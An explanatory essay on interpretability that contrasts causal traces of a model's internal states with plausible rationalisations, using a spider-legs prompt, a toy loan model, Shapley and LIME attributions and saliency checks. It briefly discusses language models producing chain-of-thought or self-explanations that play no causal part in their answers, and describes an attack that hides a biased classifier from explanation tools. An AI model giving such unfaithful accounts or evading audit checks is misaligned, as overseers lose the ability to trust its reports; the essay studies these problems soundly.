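# Tracing AI outputs to internal states, and telling explanation from rationalisation

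## What does it mean to trace a model's output to an internal state?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a given text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next piece is and adding one. Developers write the procedure that trains the network, but they don't write the rules the trained network uses to answer a question. Training produces those rules as numerical weights. So when a model gives a surprising answer, or a correct one that somebody wants to rely on, nobody can look up the reason in a design document.

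Interpretability research tries to find the reasons for a model's outputs, and mechanistic interpretability looks for them inside the network. Tracing an output to an internal state means identifying the quantities inside the network that produced it, in a way that others can check by changing those quantities and observing the output. A rationalisation is a convincing account that does not describe what produced the output. Explanations and rationalisations are both usually written as ordinary sentences with "because" in them, so readers cannot distinguish them by wording alone.

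### One prompt through a transformer

The transformer is the dominant design for language models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's top answer was 8.

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass results to one another. The vector may hold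 hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "webs". The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from layer k−1 to layer k in this form (leaving out a rescaling operation):

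mₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attentionₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = mₖ + MLPₖ(mₖ)

Here hₖ is the activation at layer k, meaning the numbers the model computes at that point for this input. Both parts only add to the stream, so the final vector equals the original embedding plus everything the layers added. At the last position, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities, and "8" has the highest probability.

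The word "spider" occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Anthropic team used a readout that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, averaged over a thousand other texts. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers. The team then swapped the "spider" component of the activations for the "ant" component at every position, changed nothing else, and let the computation continue. The top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 factual prompts with a similar unspoken middle step, this kind of swap made the expected new answer the same model's top answer 70% of the time.

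### Why a complete record explains nothing by itself

Anyone who runs the model can save every number it computes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out how odd it is that researchers still do not understand the network, even though they can observe it exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and alter any part of it as precisely as they like.

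Suppose the spider prompt is eleven tokens long, and the model has 96 layers (the depth of GPT-3, a 2020 model) and a residual stream of 10,000 numbers per token. The residual stream alone would then produce more than ten million values for one answer. Printing them all would document the answer without showing which values mattered, what any of them represented, or what the model would have done with a question about ants.

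The individual numbers also need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues note that one can rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and change the values at each coordinate without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look instead for features, which are directions or units in the activations that stand for something a person can name.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) in effect tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a complete record of a system's internal state. They used a simulation of the chip family found in the Apple I and the Atari game console, which gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors, at about 1.5 gigabytes a second, while the chip started up three video games. Engineers know how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against the right answer.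 Some transistors switched in close step with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though they had no direct relation to it. When transistors were disabled one at a time, the loss of any one of 1,560 stopped every game, and the loss of any one of another 1,565 made no difference. A few transistors stopped only one game when disabled because they belong to simple parts, such as adders, that the game happened to need, not because the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor".

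Disabling a transistor, as in that last result, is an intervention, which means deliberately changing something to see what depends on it. It established a true causal fact but still suggested a false description. A good trace therefore has to correctly identify both an internal state the output depends on and the information that state carries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on earlier philosophical work, set three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must hold information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activation misrepresent, so that the model predictably treats the input as something it is not. The ant swap tests the third condition.

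### Four kinds of account

Someone who asks why the model answered 8 could get four quite different sorts of reply.

One kind of explanation describes the data, such as "in ordinary writing, web-spinning animals and legs go with the number eight." It reports which patterns in the data accompany which outputs, but not how the model produces those outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such explanations statistical because they require only that knowing one thing changes the probability of another. By that standard, both temperature and shark attacks explain ice-cream sales, even though shark attacks don't cause them. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) treats a model as an approximation of some phenomenon in the world, and an explanation as an approximation of the model, which puts the explanation one step further from the world.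 A statement can therefore describe the phenomenon correctly but be wrong about the model.

An input attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Here "spins" and "webs" would presumably score high. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) surveys the ways of getting these scores. The simplest is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. This goes beyond describing the data because it tests the model itself. But Barez and colleagues point out that these methods find which inputs matter and leave out the computation between input and output. "Spins" and "webs" could score high in a model that first works out "spider" and then retrieves the number of legs, or equally in one that has memorised the whole phrase.

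The model can also give reasons itself. Asked why it said 8, it might write that spiders spin webs and have eight legs. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes such a self-explanation as the product of a second computation, which takes the finished answer as part of its input. That second computation may never use the internal state that led to the answer, and could build a sensible story from the answer alone. In chain of thought, the model writes out reasoning before its final answer, so the answer can depend on that text, though the order does not show that it does.

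A trace identifies the internal states behind an output and includes a way to check them. For example, activations in the middle layers represented "spider", and replacing it with "ant" changed the output from 8 to 6. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. A trace must do both. Two ways to produce a trace are activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, and attribution graphs, which map how features affected one another. Tracing requires access to the activations, which people who use a model through a company's website or programming interface often lack.

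In the spider case the self-explanation and the trace agree. But it took the trace to find that out.

### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for judging these accounts come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing them is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because its persuasiveness keeps the judge from questioning it.

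An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its output. Asking people to rate faithfulness directly doesn't work either, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation.

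Plausible accounts can still be useful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) grants that a fluent rationale can summarise a pattern or suggest a hypothesis, and objects only to treating it as identifying the source of a decision. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use and range of inputs, rather than whether it is perfectly faithful.

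Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards that are often both called faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires an explanation to produce the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness, which a trace is meant to achieve, also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's.

### Two senses of "post hoc"

The literature uses "post hoc" (Latin for "after this") in two senses, and writers can switch between them without anyone noticing. In the technical sense, a post-hoc method is one applied to a model after training, where the training wasn't changed to make the model easier to explain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the term this way. The contrast between post-hoc explanation and transparency goes back at least to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which treated them as rival ideas of what makes a model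 interpretable.

The other sense of "rationalisation" is an accusation. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses "post-hoc rationalisation" for cases where a model has already settled on its answer and then generates plausible reasoning that plays no causal part in the decision. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) applies the label much more widely, to everything short of the "one true" explanation. That seems too broad, because it puts a slightly incomplete account in the same class as an invented one. But the paper is right that an engineer correcting a fault needs to know which sort of explanation they have, and that an end user may have no way to tell.

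A trace is post hoc in the technical sense, because the researchers found "spider" by studying a model that somebody else had already trained, after it had answered. This timing does not make their account a rationalisation, just as an engineer can explain why a bridge fell by examining it after the collapse. An account is a rationalisation if it lacks a tie to the cause, regardless of when it was written. A chain of thought, for example, comes before the answer but may have had nothing to do with it. Building interpretability in from the start does not guarantee that tie either, and Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other.

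### A loan model small enough to check

A made-up model with one internal state shows the difference in full. It scores loan applicants from two inputs, income x₁ and a postcode score x₂. Neither is ever negative, and in the available data the two are always equal. The model computes

a = ReLU(x₂) and y = 2a,

where ReLU is a common operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Income has no connection to the output at all. For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 3, the internal state a is 3 and the score y is 6.

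Suppose someone explains the 6 by saying "this applicant has a high income". That statement fits every record perfectly, and so does "this applicant has a high postcode score". Both correctly describe the data, and more data of the same kind will never give a reason to prefer one over the other. Recording the internal state does not help, because a also equals the income in every row. Most people would probably find the income explanation more convincing, because lenders are supposed to care about income. It is a rationalisation because it is plausible but false of the model.

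Changing one quantity at a time settles the matter:

| What is changed | x₁ | x₂ | a | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Income set to 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Postcode score set to 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal state set to 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the income leaves the score at 6, so the income explanation is wrong. Removing the postcode score takes both a and y to zero, and setting a to zero while leaving the inputs alone also takes y to zero. Together these runs support a chain from postcode score to internal state to output. The last run alone would not be enough, since a might have depended on income. A reader could work all this out from the two short equations without any experiment, but nobody can read a large network's weights that way. However, the second and third rows describe applicants who never occur in the data. This is harmless in such a simple model,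 but in a real one an unnatural input can cause behaviour that ordinary inputs do not.

Changing the inputs was enough to refute the income story, but it would not be enough to identify the mechanism. Suppose a second model has two internal states, b = ReLU(x₂) and c = ReLU(x₂), and the score y = b + c. It gives the same output as the first model for every possible input, so no test that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish them. But setting a to zero in the first model lowers the score from 6 to 0, while setting b to zero in the second lowers it only to 3, because c still carries the postcode.

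## What do engineers and scientists need that a description of the data cannot give?

An engineer responsible for the loan model needs to know what caused a score of 6 and whether the model will behave the same way for new applicants. If the score is wrong, the engineer also needs to know what to change and how to check that the change worked. "This applicant has a high income" looks like an answer, and it does no harm as long as income and postcode score stay equal, as they always were in the old data.

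### When the data shift

Now the lender opens a branch in another city, where some people with high incomes live in low-scoring postcodes and some with low incomes live in high-scoring ones. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that the inputs a model meets in use no longer resemble the ones it learned from. The table shows the original model beside two attempts to make the score depend on income instead. (No input is negative, so the ReLU step makes no difference here.)

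| Applicant | Income x₁ | Postcode score x₂ | Original model, 2x₂ | Half repair, x₁ + x₂ | Full repair, 2x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the old data | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| New, high income | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| New, low income | 1 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

Anyone who had explained the old scores by income would expect the new applicants to get 10 and 2, but the original model gives them 2 and 10. An engineer who relied on the income explanation would also look in the wrong place for a repair, because rescaling the income column would not change any score.

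The old data also cannot show whether a repair has removed the postcode's influence, because all three versions give the same score on every old record. Setting the postcode score to zero for the old applicant does show this, because the half repair's score falls from 6 to 3 while the full repair's stays at 6. Data from the new city would eventually reveal the problem too, without anyone looking inside the model, but only after the lender had scored the people who live there.

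### What practitioners ask for, and what they do

Real engineers ask for much the same things. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs and which inputs they could drop. One organisation could already measure how far each input had drifted since training, but wanted to compare the drift with how much each input mattered to the model. For the loan model, that comparison would let the engineer ignore an alarm about income but not one about postcodes.

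The other thirty or so interviewees described how their organisations already used explanations. The main users were the engineers who built the models, mostly for debugging, and the people affected by the decisions rarely saw an explanation. The usual technique was input attribution, most often with Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the inputs. Organisations generally judged the results by whether the explanations matched what domain experts believed. This is a reasonable way to find suspicious models, since a mismatch gives the engineer something to investigate. As a test of explanations, though, it measures plausibility, so the income story would have passed.

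For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company use such tools. The researchers had identified six common problems by interviewing six other data scientists, and they built these into an exercise with 1994 US census data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average. The model learned to associate being 38 with a high income, and its charts showed a spike at that age. Only four of the eleven participants noticed anything wrong. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One did not know why 38 stood out but concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

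That participant was using a type of model simple enough to plot exactly, so the chart was faithful, and the rationalisation came from the participant. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others but rated it no less ready for deployment. About two thirds of all respondents rated it ready to some degree. A faithful account is evidently not enough if its readers will accept any chart they are given.

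The newest of these studies, *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026), reports interviews with fifteen engineers, data scientists and product owners at nine news organisations, among them the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *LA Times*. It found a need for explanations, but no organisation said that it used explainability algorithms for any purpose. Some engineers debug by picking a few readers and looking at what the system recommends to them, or by comparing a reader's history with those of the most similar readers. Three organisations have dashboards that show editors how the recommender behaves. Interviewees gave mostly mundane reasons for going no further, such as old infrastructure, lack of time and, in one case, a data science team of four.

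One recommender linked a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors objected. News organisations deal with such cases partly through business rules, which are hand-written filters on top of the learned system. Different teams sometimes write the same rule in different ways, and Kareem and colleagues recommend keeping a record of when each rule triggers. Such a record would show which rule had removed an article, but not why the learned system had paired the two articles. Without knowing why, an engineer can block this pairing but can't predict others. The study's sample is small and comes from Europe and North America, so it is weak evidence about companies that build language models.

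### Judging an explanation by what people can do with it

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. The paper defines research as actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, and if people would not have taken those actions otherwise. How actionable the research is depends on how precisely it specifies the action and how well somebody has tested it.

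Their criteria for changes to a model fit the engineer's questions fairly well. To identify the cause of an output, they ask for mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that intervening on the parts an explanation names changes the target computation as predicted and leaves unrelated behaviour intact. For unseen inputs, they ask for generalisation, meaning that a finding should hold when the input, random seed or model size changes. Specificity helps engineers decide what to change, because the named part should explain the behaviour better than the alternatives, and altering it should not damage other abilities. To judge whether a repair was worth making this way, they compare it with ordinary methods such as rewording the prompt or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

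That comparison sets a demanding standard, because an engineer who already suspected the postcode could delete that column and retrain the loan model without tracing anything, and a trace would have added nothing. A trace helps when nobody suspected the postcode. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. They also report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. Some researchers object to the standard itself, because nobody can predict which curiosity-driven findings will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues largely agree, and ask only that the field keep track of usefulness.

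An intervention can also succeed when the explanation behind it is wrong. In the second loan model, the score is the sum of two internal states, b and c, which both carry the postcode. An engineer who wrongly believed that b stood for income could still lower the score from 6 to 3 by setting b to zero.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Engineers want to know about the model. If a lending model relies on postcodes, that answers their question, whether or not postcodes are related to repayment. A scientist who trains a network on brain scans or X-rays usually wants to learn about brains or diseases, and a true account of the network may not help with that.

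*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* argues that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it do not together show how a phenomenon works. Scientists judge a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens in the world, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model's internal steps resemble the steps that produce the phenomenon, so even perfect reliability or perfect faithfulness would not establish that they do.

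The paper supports this with three cases, starting with networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays and predicted well on held-out images. Saliency maps, which are input attributions drawn over a picture, highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that label a patient's left or right side. When researchers swapped the markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients, the output changed much more than when they swapped equally large patches chosen at random, so the model did rely on the markers, as the maps indicated. But the positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers revealed which source an image came from. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance.

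Testing a network at more hospitals reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at one of them. The way staff position patients for an X-ray might correlate with the diagnosis at every hospital. A network that relies on posture would then make the same predictions as one that relies on signs of disease, for every X-ray anyone could collect. An X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two networks, but someone would have to create that case deliberately, which requires prior knowledge about the disease.

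In the remaining case, which involves no shortcut, two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one has an internal structure like the phenomenon's. A scientist who happened to have that model would infer a true mechanism from it. According to the paper, she would not know that it was true, because her evidence would have looked just as good with the other model, and she would then have believed something false.

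The argument succeeds against anyone who infers a mechanism in nature directly from a network. But the step about luck seems to prove less than the paper claims. A positive medical test is evidence of disease even though some healthy people also test positive. Likewise, if trained networks matched the structure of phenomena more often than chance would predict, a faithful trace would be some evidence about the phenomenon. No single model can establish whether they do, so the scientist still needs outside information, though she may need rather less than a full independent proof.

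Researchers could try to supply that information in advance by building known causes into the model's design, so that it can learn only mechanisms of the right kind. According to the paper, a faithful explanation would then describe a structure the researchers had put there themselves. The model could still learn other mechanisms below the level of detail they had fixed.

The paper still accepts a more modest use of the trace, which is to suggest a hypothesis that other evidence then tests. Orgad and colleagues give an example from chess, where researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Researchers can then check whether the players choose better moves, and that test does not depend on how anyone interpreted the network.

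Engineers also need to know about the world outside the network. A trace can show that an X-ray network relies on side markers, but engineers can't predict its errors at another hospital without knowing which markers that hospital uses.

### Traceability in engineering and law

Engineers used the word "traceability" before anyone traced activations. In that older sense, a system is traceable if people can follow recorded links from a requirement to the version of the software meant to meet it, and then to the tests, logs and results. These links show what ran, when, and on which data.

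The European Union's AI Act uses "traceability" in roughly this sense. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the official wording, which requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The purpose is "a level of traceability of the functioning" that suits the system's intended use. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and overseeing its operation. For certain biometric systems, the article lists minimum contents, including the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not require a record of internal states.

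appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, translates the duty into familiar tools. A log of each use helps to find the inputs behind unwanted behaviour, versioned datasets show what the model learned from, and a unique run number lets engineers reconstruct how they produced the model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of this type are still insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because they miss who had authority at each step and who made the final decision. That would be a fuller record of the events around the model, and it too would stop at the model's edge.

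The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act and delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. By that October, only one of the technical standards meant to help companies comply had appeared, and it concerned quality management. A real version of the loan model would probably fall under the 2027 date, since Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from a leasing trade association, confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

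A good log for the loan model might show that version 1.0 received an income of 3 and a postcode score of 3 at 10:42 and returned 6. An auditor could confirm every item and still believe the income story. But the log makes a later trace possible, because an engineer with the exact input and a stored copy of that version can run the model again, recover its internal states and intervene on them. Without the version number, the engineer might trace a different version from the one that scored this applicant.

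### Do complex systems have to be explained from the bottom up?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that looking for mechanisms inside large models is a mistake. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. In systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, the useful regularities tend to appear at a higher level. Large neural networks are such systems, and they often keep most of their behaviour even when researchers remove whole layers.

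Their second argument is that modern models are so large that any readable summary must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the poor record of mechanistic work. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts explained less when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would give mechanistic work fewer resources and prefer representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity spread over many neurons.

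The argument about size is a convincing reason to doubt that a whole model can be summarised. It has less force against a trace of one output, which can be short because most of what the model has learned has no bearing on that output. "Spider", for example, was a short answer to a question about one prompt. Such a trace is weakest when an engineer asks about unseen inputs, because an account of one score does not establish how far the same mechanism extends, and the missing cases may be the ones that matter.

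The two camps disagree less about levels than they first seem to, because representation engineering also reads and changes internal states, only in larger units than single neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, draw on philosophy of science to describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Anyone who knows the mechanism can see where to intervene to change the phenomenon. Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms, so a biologist can explain an animal's behaviour through its organs, an organ through its cells, and a cell through its molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. On this view, the right way to divide up a network depends on what the researcher wants to predict or control. Williams and colleagues conclude that interpretability researchers can reject the charge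 of reductionism, which they attribute to Hendrycks and Hiscott.

This freedom to choose a level does not make every account acceptable. An account in terms of large patterns must still predict what happens when somebody changes those patterns, and the income story fails that test at any level. The philosophical reply also does not answer the complaint about results. It shows that mechanistic explanation need not start from the smallest parts, but whether the work has produced enough to justify the effort is an empirical question.

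In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook propose three activities for this search, borrowed from the life sciences: dividing a behaviour into simpler functions, finding the parts of the system that carry out each function, and recombining the parts to see how they work together. They expect this to take more time and labour than applying a ready-made explanation tool, but argue that it lets engineers anticipate behaviour on new inputs.

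One example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An input attribution would highlight the label without explaining why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake understandable. Once somebody has thought of labelling an apple, an ordinary test exposes the weakness without any need to look inside the model. But knowing about the neurons gives engineers a reason to expect the same mistake with other objects and words before anyone has tried them.

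## Can an explanation built from inputs and outputs be wrong about the model?

Changing the loan model's inputs one at a time was enough to show that its score, 2x₂, depends on the postcode and not on income. Most explanation tools automate some version of this test. They need only the model's outputs, or at most its gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes), so people can apply them to models far too large to read. These tools can still be wrong about the model, often because their formula measures something other than what the user wanted to know.

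### Fitting a simple model around one answer

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a single output by approximating the model near the input that produced it. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

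For the applicant whose income and postcode score are both 3, LIME might try the pairs (2.9, 3.2) and (3.1, 2.7), which the model scores 6.4 and 5.4. With enough such pairs, the best formula is the correct one, 0·x₁ + 2·x₂, because the altered copies break the link between income and postcode that always holds in the real records.

### Two ways to divide the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this output and the average output. SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, estimates these values for machine-learning models. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the credit for input i as

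φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

The applicant's M inputs can be revealed one at a time in M! possible orders, and R ranges over these orders. S_R is the set of inputs revealed before input i in order R, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. Input i's credit is the change in the expected score when it is revealed, averaged over all the orders.

Suppose income and postcode score both average 1 in the lender's records. The average output is then 2 and the applicant's is 6, so the explanation must divide the difference of 4 between the two inputs. The expected output when only the income of 3 is known depends on how it is calculated. Conditioning on the data gives 6, because everybody in the records with an income of 3 also has a postcode score of 3. Intervening on the input means setting income to 3 and drawing the postcode score from all the records, regardless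 of income. This gives 2, because the model ignores income.

| | Nothing known | Income only | Postcode only | Both | Credit to income | Credit to postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the data | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Intervening on the inputs | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

When we condition on the data, the first input added gets credit for the whole gain of 4, so each input averages 2 across the two orders. When we intervene, the postcode gets all the credit in either order. Both rows follow Shapley's formula exactly, but anyone who reads the upper row as a list of the inputs the model uses will wrongly conclude that it uses both.

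Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational version, which conditions on the data, "true to the data". They argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. To test this, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then reset up to ten of each applicant's inputs to the average, one after another, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much further when they ordered the inputs by the interventional values, because the observational values spread credit to inputs that the model may not use.

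The observational version did better on a problem from biology. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up the values for 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise. The model they trained on this data tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Observational values spread credit across the group, and they recovered more of the 40 genes. The researchers could check this only because they had simulated the response and knew which genes produced it.

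Observational values can give credit to an input that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality from the health records of 25,535 people. They left out body mass index, but it still received credit. That credit misdescribes the model, though it could help an auditor who suspects that a model is reconstructing a forbidden input from permitted ones.

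The interventional version also has a drawback, because it runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as an income of 3 with a postcode score of 1 in the old records. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial.

Closely related inputs cause problems even after someone has settled on a version. Training on the lender's old records could have produced a model that computes 2x₁ as easily as one that computes 2x₂. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and postcode first for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are this closely related, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stay the same across equally good models, and order every pair of inputs. In the loan case, a tie would be stable across the two models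 but false of both.

### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

For years researchers judged saliency maps largely by how sensible they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps would change when they erased what a network had learned. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output end. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

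Maps drawn from the plain gradient changed when the network was randomised, as they should. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values along the way and produces cleaner pictures, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several steps of randomisation, although their pattern of positive and negative values lost its correlation with the original map almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the image itself, so the image stays visible even when the gradients are noise.

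Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to memorise shuffled training labels. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces very similar pictures.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may explain some of these failures. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network might resemble the map for a random one. They therefore paired images, such as an espresso with a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the fine-tuned network but both objects for a random one.

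The reply shows that guided backpropagation can carry information about a network. This is of limited practical help, because someone looking at the method's map for an ordinary photograph cannot tell whether that map carries such information. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that the checks may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods they tested passed the redesigned version. A method that passes has avoided one kind of failure, but its maps may still be wrong.

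### Hiding a bias from the explainer

LIME and SHAP usually query the model with altered inputs, many of which don't resemble any real record. In 2020 Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. The developer trains a detector to distinguish real records from altered ones, then applies a biased rule to the real records and a harmless rule to the altered ones. LIME and SHAP collect most of their evidence from the harmless rule, so their explanations make the model look unbiased even though its decisions about real people are biased.

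Slack and colleagues tested the attack on several real datasets, including one built around COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Both explanation tools gave innocuous accounts of classifiers designed to be extremely racist. *SHLIME* (2025), a later attempt to make the explanation tools harder to fool, reproduces charts from that work showing how often each input ranked among the top three.

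Under the attack, LIME and SHAP still calculate correctly, but they summarise the model's behaviour on made-up records that no court would submit. Comparing decisions about real defendants could still expose the bias, because the attack does not change those decisions. Observational Shapley values would avoid the made-up records in principle, but they assign some credit to inputs that the model ignores.

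### What the impossibility theorem rules out

An attribution can mislead even when nobody intends it to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients share two properties that people usually consider strengths. They are complete, meaning the attributions add up to the difference between this output and the average output for some baseline. They are also linear, meaning that when a model simply adds separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get alone. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes near a given input.

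A model with one input is enough to see why. The table gives the scores that three invented models assign to four incomes.

| Income | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat model | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Valley model | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Hill model | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose an applicant's income is 3 and the baseline income is 1. With only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 3 minus the score at 1, which is zero for all three models. But raising income from 3 to 4 leaves the first model's score unchanged, raises the second's by 2 and lowers the third's by 2, so someone who has only the attribution cannot tell the applicant whether earning more would raise the score.

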